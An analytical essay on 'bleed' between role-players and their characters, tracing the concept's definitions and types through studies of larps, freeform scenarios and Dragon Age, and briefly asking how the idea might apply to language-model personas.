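# Bleed between player and character: its directions, its types, and their counterparts in language models

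## Players, characters and language-model personas

In role-playing games, bleed is the crossing of feelings, thoughts, habits or relationships between a player and their character. It can happen in either direction. Fondness for a friend can lead a player to have their character trust the friend's character for no reason in the story, and a frightening evening in character can leave a player uneasy around someone who was frightening only in character. Players and designers coined the word, and role-playing scholars later divided bleed into types.

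Chat systems built on language models also play characters. The same system can answer one user as a pirate captain and the next as a polite assistant. Whether anything like bleed happens between the assistant and the captain depends partly on how these systems work and partly on what bleed is, and the literature on bleed is about people.

### How a player acts for a character

*A Brief Introduction to Role-playing Games and Cousin Activities* (Bowman, Diakolambrianou and colleagues, 2025) describes role-playing games as collaborative storytelling in which participants take on fictional characters for a limited time and improvise together. In a tabletop game such as *Dungeons & Dragons*, they sit around a table, often with dice and a sheet of paper for each character. One participant, the game master, narrates events and speaks for the characters no other player controls. The other players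 say what their own characters do, switching freely between "I draw my sword" and "she draws her sword".

The sociologist Gary Alan Fine held that role-playing takes place in several social frames at once. The participants are people with ordinary lives, players following the rules of a game, and characters inside a story. Bowman and colleagues illustrate this with a player who wants her character to climb a castle wall. She announces the attempt and rolls a die, and the game master checks the result against the rules and describes whether the character climbs or falls in the story. In writing on bleed, "player" usually covers both the person and the participant in the game.

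Live action role-playing, or larp, needs much less description. The players physically act out their characters, usually with no audience but one another. When a character crosses the room or shouts at a rival, the player does too, and the rival's player hears the shouting. Some larps use costumes, props and special locations, while others take place in a bare classroom. Game masters are usually present, but they may not narrate at all.

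*The Positive Negative Experience in Extreme Role-Playing* (Montola, 2010) gives the example of *Ground Zero*, a larp about a Cuban Missile Crisis that ends in nuclear war. The characters sit in a bomb shelter and listen to newscasts about the destruction of the American East Coast until the electricity fails. A bomb then hits the city above them, with roaring sound effects, and the players sit in the dark for hours along with their characters. In written accounts afterwards, the players called the game distressing and also remarkably good. They wrote under their own names for the organisers, which is a reason to discount the praise a little.

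Nordic freeform, which people mostly play in and around Danish and Swedish conventions, mixes larp, tabletop play and improvised theatre. Players wear no costumes, and everything happens in one room with a game master. Designers often write the scenarios down so that other groups can play them. Montola studied one of these, *The Journey*, which takes four players about three hours. Its characters cross a ruined world. The Stranger guides the group, The Man protects The Mother, and The Mother looks after The Daughter. Each player receives instructions for each of 26 scenes. The Stranger takes The Mother as his lover, partly in exchange for his protection, and when the hunger becomes unbearable he murders The Daughter for food. The players cannot prevent these events, but they decide how and why they happen, and they speak the lines.

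These forms overlap. A larp in a meeting room can look like a tabletop game, and some players use "larp" and "freeform" interchangeably. Players also differ in how much control they feel they have over the character. In *Theory, Key Concepts, and Inspirational Materials*, another chapter of the same textbook, Diakolambrianou, Bowman and colleagues (2025) list images that range from the character as a marionette to the character as a possessing force. They note that many deeply immersed players compare themselves to a passenger in a car.

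### One crossing in each direction

Bleed-in runs from player to character. In the standard example, which Montola quotes from the designers' collective Vi åker jeep, a player's affection for another player affects how her character sees the other's character. For instance, a town guard might have every reason to arrest a smuggler but let the smuggler go with a warning because their players are old friends. Nothing in the story explains the leniency, though the other players may assume the guard is soft-hearted.

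Bleed-out runs from character to player. One of the men who played The Man in *The Journey* told Montola that he had been afraid to look The Stranger in the face, and that he "still was somehow afraid of the player long after the game was over". The Man had good reason to fear The Stranger, but the person who played The Stranger had only followed the instructions for the scenes.

Montola's interviews cannot show how common this is, because he spoke to 15 very experienced players of two games designed to be extreme. A few of them kept negative feelings towards the players of their antagonists for at least some days, while most felt unusually close to at least some of the people they had played with. Montola interviewed the players of *The Journey* within a week of play, so "long after" probably means days. Still, this player could identify the fear as The Man's and also report it as his own.

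In *Bleed as Intrapersonal Conflict*, Hugaas argues that strong bleed-in only leads people to play a character a little differently than they intended, whereas bleed-out can affect their whole sense of self.

### Alibi

Hugaas (2024), in *Bleed and Identity*, defines what role-players call alibi as a social contract, more or less unconscious, in which players agree not to hold each other accountable as players for what their characters do. He credits the idea to Montola, who more loosely describes play as a "social alibi for non-ordinary things". For example, a player whose character murders another player's character relies on alibi when she says that her character did it, not her.

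Hugaas also quotes a definition from Deterding's *Alibis for Adult Play* (2018), which asks how adults manage to play without embarrassment. It defines an alibi as a "motivational account" that keeps onlookers from drawing unflattering conclusions about a person from what they see that person do. A motivational account is a reason that someone gives, or could give, for an action. Even a false reason can serve as an alibi if it makes the unflattering explanation deniable. In the party game Twister, for example, players put their hands and feet on coloured spots and end up in a tangle. A player who touches a stranger can point to the rules, so nobody has to conclude that the touching was the aim.

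Deterding distinguishes the excuse for conduct inside a game from the excuse an adult may need for playing at all, as when a parent builds a model railway and calls it time with the child. Only the first bears on bleed. Under Hugaas's definition, an alibi depends on the group accepting it, so a player loses it when friends stop accepting "it was my character". Under Deterding's, a plausible alibi can also work on a bystander who never agreed to anything. Neither version excuses everything, and Hugaas warns that some players exploit alibi to behave in ways that are unacceptable both in the game and outside it.

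Alibi frees players from blame for what their characters do, but it doesn't necessarily change how other players feel about them. The player of The Man had no grounds to blame the player of The Stranger for the murder, but he was still afraid of that player.

It is unclear whether more alibi increases or reduces bleed. Hugaas thinks that freedom from blame lets people perform characters very unlike themselves and lowers the defences that normally protect their self-image, so that more of the experience can affect them. Bowman (2022), in *Bleed*, suggests the opposite, since a character who resembles the player leaves less alibi, and designers who hope for bleed use such characters. Diakolambrianou and colleagues list both stronger alibi and characters close to home among the suggested ways to produce bleed, but admit that there are no real data on what works. Part of the disagreement is verbal,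 since Bowman uses "alibi" for the psychological distance between player and character, and Hugaas uses it for an agreement about accountability. A player can have complete protection from blame while playing somebody very like herself. Montola describes designers who want roughly that combination and try to keep the alibi intact while weakening the sense of safety that normally surrounds play.

### Why bleed needs a boundary

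Bleed requires a boundary between player and character. A woman's ordinary kindness to her friend becomes bleed-in when her character shows the same kindness without having a reason to feel it. Writers on games have several names for this boundary. Montola calls it the "interaction membrane", a phrase he takes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, and many scholars call it the magic circle, inside which the rules and meanings of the game replace the ordinary ones. Bowman describes bleed as what spills from one social frame into another, and treats it as a sign that the circle is porous.

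Bleed requires a boundary between player and character that lets something through, but a player who lost the boundary altogether could not tell that anything had crossed it. Bowman similarly writes that being "self" and "other" at the same time gives players enough distance to perceive the spillover. Bowman and colleagues retell an extreme case from improvised theatre, which they compare to bleed. The comedian Cariad Lloyd played the wife of a character dressed like David Bowie in a show that ran for 53 hours without a break. She recalled that about halfway through, she believed she was married to David Bowie. The comparison works because Lloyd could afterwards say which belief was hers and which belonged to the part.

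Diakolambrianou and colleagues caution that "player" and "character" are not really distinct entities, and that in a game people sometimes reach parts of themselves that feel more authentic than their daily selves. If a shy player discovers through a bold character that she was bold all along, it is hard to say what passed between them, or in which direction. I don't think this objection defeats the concept of bleed, but it limits what the boundary between player and character can be.

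 It has to be a convention about which acts and feelings count as the character's, rather than a wall between two complete persons.

A claim of bleed therefore implies a comparison. Saying that the fear came from The Man assumes that his player would not have feared this particular person without the game. Players make that comparison from memory, but a researcher can test a language model by asking it the same questions with and without the character.

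### The vocabulary of language models

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It produces a reply by adding one piece and repeating the calculation. The calculation depends on the model's weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers first set the weights in pretraining, in which the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. They then turn this general text predictor into a chat model by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights and so the model's behaviour in all later conversations.

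The context is all the text that the model processes as it writes, including the user's messages and its own earlier replies. Many conversations open with a system prompt, which contains instructions, usually from the application's developer. Text in the context can shape the rest of a conversation, but it does not change the model's weights. As the model processes text, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which researchers can record and alter.

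The default assistant is the character that a chat model presents when nobody has told it to play another. An assigned persona is a character set by a prompt, such as the pirate captain. "Play" here means that the model produces the kind of text the character would produce, whether or not any feelings lie behind it.

The default assistant is the obvious counterpart to the player, and the assigned persona to the character, although it is disputed who in a model, if anyone, could count as the player. If anything comparable to bleed happens in a model, bleed-in would be the assistant's manners or opinions appearing in the persona, and bleed-out would be the persona's appearing in the assistant once the role is over. A person remembers a larp after it ends, but a persona can outlast its role in a model only if some trace of it remains, for instance in the context or, after further training, in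 the weights.

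## 2007 to 2010: the first definitions and the two directions

The role-playing designer and theorist Emily Care Boss coined the word "bleed" in 2007, in a talk at Ropecon, a Finnish role-playing convention. Bowman reports that the talk was about bringing romance and gender into games, and that Boss asked in its title whether they were "too hot to handle". Romance makes bleed easy to notice. Two players whose characters are in love have to flirt and quarrel in person, and afterwards neither can be certain how much of the warmth between them came from the characters.

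Boss's glossary on her website, Black and Green Games, defines bleed as "the overlap between player and character emotions" and adds that it may be positive or negative. The glossary lists articles from as late as 2022, so its wording may differ from what she told the audience in 2007. The definition doesn't specify a direction, so the emotion could start with either the player or the character.

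### How the jeepform designers used the idea

The first online definition came from Vi åker jeep, the designers' collective whose members included Boss. According to the entry in its dictionary, which Montola quotes, a player experiences bleed when her character's thoughts and feelings influence her own, "or vice versa". As bleed increases, the border between player and character becomes "more and more transparent". This definition covers both directions and includes thoughts as well as feelings, although the entry's examples are fear and affection.

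The collective calls its branch of Nordic freeform "jeepform". Tobias Wrigstad, one of its designers, explained the style in a chapter of Montola and Stenros's *Playground Worlds* (2008), a collection for that year's Nordic role-playing conference. He objects to dice and elaborate rules because they simulate a world instead of helping the story along. He thinks facing a suicidal teenage daughter makes a more powerful scene than facing a boatload of orcs. He also wants players to know the secrets of each other's characters. If everyone knows that Manny is falling for Phyllis, the other players can arrange for the two to be alone, or have someone flirt with Phyllis to make Manny jealous.

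In his *Playground Worlds* chapter, Wrigstad describes influence in both directions between player and character, though he never uses the word "bleed". He separates the events of the story from the "meta play", his term for the players' dealings with one another. He suggests that in a game about infidelity, the story may be just a way to affect the players through their characters. A game master can also affect the characters through the players, for instance by showing a horror film before a horror game or by leaving a window open during a scenario set in the Arctic. He also asks whether a game can use the fact that two players are a couple.

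*No Sign of Alex*, which Wrigstad wrote with Jan Salomonsson in 2001, applies this to confusion. The game is about memory and misconception. The players' character texts contain inconsistencies and things that the characters should probably not know, and the game master constantly lies. Wrigstad hopes this will make the players feel as unsure of the truth as their characters, but he doesn't report whether it did. The game is six years older than Boss's talk, so some designers were already trying to produce bleed before she named it.

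In the dictionary entry, the collective claims as a rule of thumb for horror that it is often harder to scare the player through the character than to scare the character through the player. This would explain the horror film, since a player who is already nervous plays a nervous character without trying to.

### Direct and indirect bleed

Montola brought these ideas into academic game studies in 2010. In his account, bleed-in happens when players' ordinary lives influence the game, and bleed-out happens when the game influences the players despite the "protective framing" of play. Both definitions are broader than the collective's because neither requires the character to have a feeling that the player then comes to share.

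The protective frame, a term Montola takes from Michael Apter, is a player's sense of being safe because this is only play. Designers who want bleed weaken the frame but not the alibi, for example by making players break a taboo or look each other in the eye. He writes that players of such games "pretend to believe that this is just a game". They need the pretence for the alibi, but they know it won't protect them completely.

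One of his examples is *Fat Man Down*, a freeform game about obesity. The group casts its fattest male player as a man whose obesity is destroying his life, and the other players' improvised lines turn into personal attacks on him. They can attribute the insults to their characters, but they are insulting the player's real body. Even so, the designer meant the game to be much harder on them than on the player they insult.

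Montola distinguishes two kinds of bleed-out by comparing the player's feeling with the character's. In direct bleed, the player's response resembles the character's, as when both are afraid of the same person. He considers this similar to character immersion, the absorbed state in which a player seems to think and feel as the character. In indirect bleed, the player has a strong feeling that the character lacks. His example is a player who feels guilty about the actions of a remorseless character.

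Whether a player's guilt counts as bleed when the character felt none depends on the definition. In *The Journey*, The Stranger murders The Daughter. Suppose his player gives him no remorse and then goes home feeling guilty. On a strict reading of the collective's definition, it is hard to say what passed from character to player, since The Stranger had no guilt. On the wider description, the guilt is bleed because the game influenced the player. But that description would also include the boredom caused by a dull game, which would make the word of little use.

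The guilt differs from boredom because people normally feel guilty about what they themselves have done. This player killed nobody. The Daughter never existed, and the script required the murder. His guilt makes sense only if he is treating The Stranger's act as partly his own, which alibi is supposed to prevent. The act has carried over from the character to the player, and the guilt comes from the player's own conscience. Someone who watched the same scene in a film might feel horror or pity, but would have less reason to feel guilty because they neither chose nor spoke the words.

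He may instead feel guilty because he performed the murder so well that he frightened the person playing The Daughter. That would be ordinary guilt about something he did to another player, and no bleed would have taken place. An interviewer would have to ask whether he feels guilty about killing The Daughter or about scaring her player, and he might not know. If the guilt comes during the scene and he lets The Stranger hesitate, a feeling the character lacked has changed how he plays the character, so bleed-out has led to bleed-in.

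Montola warns that bleed has no psychological definition and that people have not always used the word consistently. He treats it as a "design rhetoric", a way for designers to talk about the effects they want, and thinks it has common ground with older ideas such as immersion and flow (complete absorption in an activity). His interviews therefore record what players said had happened to them in games that aimed for bleed, and do not measure bleed itself.

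### Fifteen players of two games

Ten of the players had taken part in Wrigstad's *Gang Rape* (2008), a short scenario about sexual violence, and five in *The Journey*. Wrigstad's scenario is partly a protest against how hard it is to get convictions in Swedish courts. Everyone reads the full instructions before agreeing to play, and nobody touches anyone during the assault. The attackers' players must describe their characters' actions without pausing, while looking the victim's player in the eye. The victim's player decides what the attackers feel. Wrigstad kept the characters thin so that players could not hide behind them.

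Montola found his interviewees at role-playing conventions in Norway, Denmark and Sweden in 2009 and 2010, and staged no games for the study. He interviewed every player of Wrigstad's game he could reach. For *The Journey* he looked only for players of The Man and The Mother, because he expected those roles to produce the "positive negative experience" of his title, an unpleasant experience that players value. The 15 interviewees had played in nine sessions altogether, and many had role-played for 10 to 20 years. Four players of Wrigstad's game were recalling a session from more than a year earlier.

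Most of them described physical reactions. One man who had played an attacker was shaking by the end of the scene and couldn't stop during lunch. A player of The Mother almost vomited, and another sweated through the whole game and was freezing by the end. One man had seen other participants shake and waited for the same thing to happen to him, but noticed nothing.

Montola explains much of this through cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they act against their good opinion of themselves. Alibi lets the players perform acts that disgust them, and the characters are too thin to help them explain the acts away. In *The Journey* the fixed script adds helplessness. One player of The Mother had never felt such a strong desire to change things. This fits direct bleed, because The Mother feels much the same when she cannot protect her daughter. Disgust at one's own cruelty fits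 indirect bleed better. The sweating and shaking are harder to classify, because performing a difficult scene in front of other people can make anyone nervous. The player who ended up freezing also said that she tends to get cold when she is nervous.

Most players felt closer to each other afterwards, whether their characters had been allies or enemies, and this raises a similar problem. One player of a victim felt much closer to the two players of the attackers, though she knew nothing more about them than before. Nothing between the characters accounts for this warmth, so it cannot be direct bleed. A shared ordeal explains it better, and Montola compares the games to bungee jumping and extreme sports, which also create fellowship. The players had also cooperated throughout. One victim's player had used her control over the attackers' feelings to push a reluctant player to continue, and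 told him in the interview that she hoped it had been okay.

The man who remained afraid of The Stranger's player is a better case of bleed-out, because his fear matched his character's. He also had the worst time of the interviewees. He cried a lot during *The Journey* and took frequent short breaks to ease his breathing. He thought about leaving but stayed, possibly out of respect for the other players, and he still had bad feelings about the game when he answered Montola's questions. He had also come to see his character, The Man, as embodying faults he despises in conformist people. He therefore experienced both direct bleed, in sharing The Man's fear, and indirect bleed, in judging him from outside.

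His group held no debriefing, the conversation in which players talk over a game after it ends, and he regretted that. Players of Wrigstad's game considered their debriefings vital. One group debriefed immediately and another ten hours later. We can't tell from a single case whether the fear lasted because of what happened to The Man, because nobody talked it through, or because the whole evening had been so unpleasant.

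Other players of The Man also had trouble. Montola writes that players loathed the character's inaction and found it hard to understand. One player quit early, and the game master took over the role. Another did not regret playing but "could have done without it". He thought the game was brilliant but was unsure whether he wanted to make his friends feel that bad. By contrast, none of the interviewed players of Wrigstad's game expressed regret. They had read the whole booklet beforehand, while players of *The Journey* discover its themes and intensity as they play.

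Guilt appears in the interviews too. After Wrigstad's game, a man who had played an attacker felt that he also needed help, but most of the attention went to the victim's player, and his guilt made it hard to ask. Montola does not record whether he felt guilty about his character's acts or about what he himself had said to a real person.

Interviews like these can show that some people carry fear or guilt out of a game, and what that is like. The choice of interviewees could distort the picture in either direction. Montola did not interview those who read the booklet and declined to play, or the player who quit *The Journey*, so he probably missed some bad experiences. But he also sought out The Man and The Mother, so he probably found more strong reactions than he would have among all the players.

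The study also had no control group, such as people who read the same lines aloud without playing characters or who watched others play. There is therefore no way to tell how much of the distress came from playing The Man and how much came from spending three hours with a bleak story. Montola calls his material "a collection of experts' insights" and declines to judge whether the games are psychologically safe. He does cite Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving other people painful electric shocks. Afterwards, 84% were glad to have taken part, and a medical examiner who interviewed 40 of them found no evidence of traumatic reactions. These results are only weak evidence that *The Journey* is safe, because its players went through something quite different.

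### Falling in love with a scripted character

At the same 2010 conference, Waern, in *I'm in love with someone that doesn't exist!!*, asked whether a single-player computer game could also cause bleed. She studied *Dragon Age: Origins* (2009), in which the player's character leads a party of companions on a quest. Up to three of them are available for romance, depending on the character's gender. The companions speak lines from branching scripts. Gifts and actions that a companion likes raise an approval score, and when the score is high enough, the player's character can flirt. Approval also makes companions stronger in battle, so a player may start a romance for purely tactical reasons.

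The most elaborate romance is with Alistair, the illegitimate son of a dead king, and only female characters can pursue it. It usually ends badly, with Alistair leaving the player's character or sacrificing himself for her. The two marry only if the player makes a morally questionable choice.

Waern began her research after Alistair broke up with her character, which moved her deeply and left her dissatisfied. She found many players online who felt the same. She searched for the companions' names together with the word "romance", scanned the first 100 to 300 results, and continued until she stopped finding new kinds of attachment. She collected 62 entries from forums, blogs and published articles. She chose them for variety, so she gives no statistics, and they cannot show how common any reaction was. Some may also be insincere. The only outright declaration of love she found for Morrigan,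 another companion, was exaggerated and possibly fake.

Some of the reactions seem sincere. One player had trouble sleeping after her elf, who was with Alistair, slept with another companion, Zevran. A journalist saw a newspaper picture of Zevran with another man and felt slightly jealous. The player whose words became the article's title regularly dreamed about Alistair and thought about him "far too much to be considered healthy".

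Waern argues that the designers encouraged bleed-in and thereby made bleed-out more likely. They wrote the main romances to suit the player's probable gender and sexual preference, assuming that most people choose a character of their own gender. The player's character has no voice and only occasionally appears clearly on screen, so players can imagine her much as they like. Many of her possible replies have the same effect on the story, so players can pick whichever suits their idea of her. Players eventually have to choose between companions, and while comparing them, they imagine extra virtues in the one they prefer. After putting so much of themselves into the character, some players come to feel the love the story gives her.

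One man's contrasting experience also supports this. He played a woman who pursued Alistair, but he had been an awkward, joking teenager himself and ended up relating to Alistair. The romance didn't fit him, and he didn't share his character's feelings.

One problem with the last step of the argument is that the protagonist of *Dragon Age* has few feelings apart from those the player gives her. A player who adores Alistair will choose the affectionate replies, and her character will then seem to be in love. That love came from the player, so nothing needs to have passed back to her from the character. People also develop crushes on film heroes without playing a character. Waern believes that films make audiences empathise with characters without actively sharing their emotions, but she did not compare players with film fans, and she likens the attachment to the way teenagers idolise male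 stars.

A case from a second playthrough is more convincing. One player had romanced Alistair and then started the game again with a new character. She could not let the new character flirt with him, because it felt like flirting with a friend's boyfriend. She knew this was irrational, since neither the new character nor this Alistair had ever met the old one. A simple crush would have given her a reason to romance him again. Instead, she still felt that Alistair belonged with her first character, which was bleed-out, and that feeling limited how she played the second, which was bleed-in.

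One complication in the interviews about *The Journey* is that The Man's player could become afraid of the person playing The Stranger. A computer runs Alistair, so nobody can confuse a player's affection for him with affection for another player, or explain it by a shared ordeal. The player also has nobody to hold her accountable for what her character does or to debrief with afterwards. The player who dreamed about Alistair looked for company on a forum instead, and joked that his admirers would need a support group.

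A scripted character also cannot love one player more than another. In a doctoral thesis, Ntelia argues that attachment to such characters is not love, because love requires someone who can choose us in return. These characters can still hurt a player's feelings. One of 54 players interviewed for Contexts' *Gaming on Romance* recalled her shock when Mordin, an alien in the *Mass Effect* games, told her he was not interested in her romantically. She called the experience "amazing" despite the pain, much as many of Montola's interviewees valued games that had made them miserable.

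Waern leaves open whether the players' feelings are love in any psychological sense. Her claim about bleed depends instead on whose feelings they are. Bowman points out that the term developed around players and the characters they play themselves, and Alistair is not the player's character. A player's love for him is direct bleed only if her own character also loves him and she has come to share that love. If she merely finds him charming, she is like a reader who likes a character in a novel.

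## 2012 to 2018: thoughts, relationships and personality are added

Bowman widened the concept of bleed while studying why role-playing groups fall apart. For *Social Conflict in Role-Playing Communities* (Bowman, 2013), she interviewed 20 people from the United States and 10 from Europe between February 2011 and January 2012. They played tabletop games, larps and online games. Many talked about long campaigns, in which players may keep the same characters for years, whereas the players Montola interviewed had finished with theirs in an evening.

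In the article, bleed is the effect of a player's "thoughts, feelings, physical state, and relationship dynamics" on the character, and the reverse. Earlier writers had concentrated on emotion, which Bowman thought might be too narrow to explain players' experiences. Three interviewees, for instance, mentioned physical discomfort affecting a character's emotions. A player with a headache might make a patient queen snap at her courtiers.

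The study treats thoughts less consistently. The jeepform designers had already included them in their definition, but Bowman leaves them out when she describes bleed again later in the article, then treats them as a result of emotion. Her example is metagaming, in which a player acts on information that the character doesn't have. A player who has overheard which character is the traitor might normally ignore this, but if the traitor's player has just annoyed her, her character may suddenly become suspicious of the traitor.

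### Grudges, grief and a punch

Bowman asked for cases in which bleed had harmed the interviewees or their groups. As examples of bleed-in, eight people described players who avoided, distrusted or attacked the characters of people they disliked, and eight described players who took out everyday frustrations in the game. One game master, Bill Maxwell, threw out a player who had used a game to act out an abuse fantasy about a former lover. Other players, including Maxwell's brother, were still angry about it fifteen years later.

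Some of these examples stretch the concept of bleed. Three interviewees mentioned people who flirted in character because they were attracted to the other player, and four mentioned "trolling", in which someone targets a character to hurt its player. Someone who does either on purpose is using the character as cover. Bowman later described bleed as mostly unconscious, which would exclude the deliberate cases.

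As examples of bleed-out, ten people said crying in character had a lasting effect on them, and five knew of friendships that had ended because of conflicts between characters. One man grieved for a year after his first character died. His grief can't be direct bleed, because a dead character has no grief for the player to share. It may be more like mourning the hero of a long series of novels, although the player had also lost his own part in the story.

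Fourteen interviewees said that playing a character for a long time creates a strong attachment to it. This is the most frequent entry in Bowman's list of bleed-out. Attachment may make bleed more likely, but it isn't clearly a feeling that passes from character to player, because the character doesn't feel attached to itself in that way.

In another case, a player discovered during a game that two characters were having a secret affair. The player punched one of the two people playing them, leaving a bruise that lasted for weeks, and felt betrayed by both people for several months. Bowman lists this under bleed-in, along with other stories of players attacking people they disliked. But at least part of this was bleed-out, because the affair took place in the game and the sense of betrayal continued after the game ended. She says that she sorted the accounts by her own judgement and offers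 them for debate.

Her numbers are counts of how many people brought up a theme, and she calls them rough estimates. She recruited through a conference, online calls and her own acquaintances, and sought out experienced players and organisers. The interviews therefore can't show how often bleed harms a group, or whether harmful bleed is more common than the pleasant kind. Players in quite different kinds of games recognised the experience, though many of the Americans were surprised to learn that there was a word for it.

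### The 2015 article

Bowman presented the wider definition to players in *Bleed: The Spillover Between Player and Character*, which Nordiclarp.org published in March 2015. Bowman names the same four kinds of content as in the study and again allows them to cross in both directions. The study had looked for damage to groups, while the article also covers ordinary play and gives thoughts the same weight as the other three kinds. The article soon reached people outside larp, including one on a forum for role-players of the online game *Final Fantasy XIV* who admitted to a lot of bleed with their first character.

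In a Chinese version on the gaming site Gcores, she explains that people usually describe bleed in terms of emotion because emotions are the least voluntary part of behaviour. She adds that thoughts from outside the game always accompany these emotions. For example, a player may think that Johnny is insulting her character again, as he does whenever they play together, and her character may later explode with anger.

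The thought about Johnny doesn't really cross over, though, because the character has never heard of him and feels only the anger. A better example of a thought crossing over would involve little emotion, such as someone who plays a loyal monarchist for a year and afterwards finds the arguments for monarchy more convincing. Hugaas didn't give this type its own name until 2019.

The same article describes two best friends who unintentionally repeat their friendship in the game. Their characters might be strangers who confide in each other within minutes. The characters acquire the friends' affection, along with habits of trust and turn-taking that the friends may hardly notice. This example justifies widening the definition better than the one about Johnny does, because much of what the characters acquire is not emotion.

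### Ego bleed

Whitney "Strix" Beltrán, whom Bowman describes as a depth psychologist, coined the term "ego bleed" in *Yearning for the Hero Within*, a 2012 essay on larp and myth. The term extends bleed beyond emotion to personality. In *The RPG Self*, Bastarrachea Magnani quotes her description of ego bleed as a process in which "fragments of personality" pass in both directions between players and characters, with immediate and long-term results.

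According to Hugaas, Beltrán found the general term too ambiguous and defined ego bleed in opposition to emotional bleed. If a quiet woman plays a ship's captain for a weekend and drives home still furious with the mutineers, that is emotional bleed. She may instead calm down by Monday but start taking charge of meetings at work, and still be doing so months later. Ego bleed is meant to explain this kind of change, where something other than an emotion seems to have crossed from character to player. In the other direction, five participants in Bowman's study complained about players who would not vary their characters' personalities, which might be ego bleed-in or just a lack of range.

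The distinction between emotion and personality is harder to apply to feelings that can also be traits. By Night Studios' *Ritualizing Larp* gives the example of a player who feels more confident after playing an influential character in *Vampire: The Masquerade*, a game about scheming vampires. If her confidence fades by the end of the week, it looks like an emotion. If it lasts for a year, it looks more like part of her personality. An interviewer who meets her the morning after the game therefore can't tell which type of bleed has occurred.

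Beltrán used the psychiatrist Carl Jung's ideas to explain ego bleed. Jung believed that below each person's own memories lies a collective unconscious, which all humans inherit. It contains archetypes, figures such as the Great Mother that recur in dreams and myths. Individuals also have complexes, which are clusters of emotion and memory around a theme, and a shadow, the parts of themselves that they repress. Jung thought a person could become more balanced and whole by confronting this material, a process he called individuation.

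On this view, someone who plays a hero experiences the archetype's ways of acting and feeling from inside, rather than just imitating brave people, and may afterwards make some of them part of herself. Hugaas calls ego bleed-out one of the mechanisms of individuation. Beltrán's second essay, *Shadow Work* (2013), covers less flattering material. Bastarrachea Magnani cites it on repression in gaming subcultures and on players who act out what they have repressed. On this account, a gentle person who plays a tyrant with surprising enthusiasm might be meeting her shadow.

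In *Imaginação Ativa, individuação e narrativas de role-playing* (2017), Bowman compares role-playing with Jung's "active imagination", in which a person converses with archetypal figures in fantasy. In active imagination the person speaks as herself, usually alone and for a therapeutic purpose, whereas a role-player speaks as the figure, in company and mostly for fun. Bowman concludes that individuation through role-playing is possible, but only if players value the process and reflect on it afterwards. This reflection makes it difficult to know how much of the change came from playing the character and how much from thinking about it.

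A reader can reject archetypes and still accept the basic claim of ego bleed, that traits can cross between player and character and may last longer than emotions do. The captain's player has spent two days giving orders and watching people obey them, and that practice alone, without an inherited image of the hero, might explain why she now speaks up at work. Hugaas mentions players who deliberately call on a character in difficult situations. Someone who has played a very patient person may "channel" that character during a stressful day because she learned in the game that she can be patient.

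Without archetypes, however, there is no reason to expect mythic characters to affect their players more than other characters do. If the captain's player would have gained as much from playing a self-assured accountant, the myth added nothing. Hugaas points out that archetypes may also be products of culture, in which case some ego bleed resembles the crossing of ideas. For example, a player might get her idea of a hero from films and then try to live by it.

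Either way, the woman may have chosen to play the captain because she was already becoming bolder, and she might have spoken up at work without the larp. Four of Bowman's interviewees stressed that characters express parts of the player, and at least two said that characters let them show sides of themselves that they never could elsewhere.

### Romance and rivalry

Players discussed relationships long before anyone defined relationship bleed. Bowman's 2022 list of types still includes romantic bleed but no general category for relationships. In 2024 Hugaas noted that people had written extensively around the subject without defining it. He drew his working definition, that aspects of social relationships bleed between player and character, from everyday usage and discussions of romance.

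Romance may have received most of the attention because so many players want it. In the survey for Geek Girls' *Love, romance and larp* (2016), a clear majority of respondents wanted romantic relationships in their larps, and a few hoped to avoid playing them. Some couples set limits; Tara Clapper, whom Bowman interviewed, said that her larp characters don't have intimate relationships because she is married. Six interviewees had seen jealousy when someone with a partner in the group played intimate scenes with someone else. Six also knew couples who had met through role-playing and later married, but people meet their spouses through other hobbies too, so these marriages aren't evidence of bleed.

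The game designer Sanne Harder described romantic bleed-out in *Larp Crush: The What, When, and How* (2018). She treats the crush as a form of limerence, which she defines, in a passage Bowman quotes, as an often involuntary state of being attached to someone "to the point of obsession". Limerence is stronger than the warmth left over from a pleasant scene, and it may explain why telling the person that the romance was fictional doesn't necessarily help, since they already know that.

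Unlike Alistair in *Dragon Age*, a lover in a larp is played by someone who really did hold another player's gaze and listen to her secrets. That could attract her to him even without the characters' romance. Knowing whether she is attracted to the man himself or to qualities that only his character had would help separate bleed from an ordinary crush. If she loses interest as soon as they have coffee, the attraction probably came from his character, but if she likes him even more, it may be an ordinary crush on someone she met through the larp.

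It is also unclear whether a crush amounts to a relationship. If two characters love each other but only one of their players goes home in love, one person's feeling has crossed over, and "emotional bleed" describes that well enough. A relationship includes more than feelings, such as who defers to whom and what each expects of the other. If a player finds herself asking the captain's player for permission to leave the pub, the characters' relationship has affected the players even if neither feels anything in particular.

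Stephanie Howsare, who ran an online *Vampire* game, gave Bowman a case with both elements. After one of Howsare's characters died, another player's character repeatedly fell in unrequited love with her later characters, who had no part in the earlier romance, in an attempt to recreate the lost bond. The repetition suggests that the player wanted the old arrangement back and kept trying to fit Howsare's new characters into it, whereas a lingering feeling might explain a single attempt.

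Rivalries can also cross in both directions. Two players who have quarrelled over money may turn their characters into enemies, and a feud between characters can leave their players on bad terms. Twelve interviewees thought competitive play could cause conflict outside the game. Howsare herself received death threats when her character staged a coup and became the vampire prince. The threats were addressed, as she put it, to "I – not my character". She knew they weren't serious, but she was in shock and felt she couldn't go on playing if this was what being prince involved.

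Players who meet only in character are especially likely to make this mistake, because they know little else about each other. Brandi Dunn told Bowman that when she was new, she had assumed people were like their characters. She recommended meeting them for coffee, and fourteen interviewees gave similar advice about getting to know other players outside the game. Such meetings could correct a mistaken belief that the prince's player is ruthless, but they would help less if someone already knows she is kind and still tenses up when she enters the room, as the player of The Man did after *The Journey*.

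Leonard and Thurman (2018), in *Bleed-out on the Brain*, also treat relationships between players as a separate subject. They note that bleed-out can create and strengthen friendships in a larp community as well as cause conflict. This usefully corrects the focus of interviews that asked mainly about harm.

### Emancipatory bleed

The game designer Jonaya Kemper introduced emancipatory bleed in 2017, in an essay about playing *Fortune & Felicity*, a larp set in the Regency era. She used her own experience to explain how a player might explore race, class and gender safely. In the definition that Bowman quotes, players who live with "a double consciousness or a fractured identity" because of marginalisation can use larp and the resulting bleed to reduce the harm. Double consciousness is W. E. B. Du Bois's term for the experience of people who see themselves through the eyes of a society that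 looks down on them.

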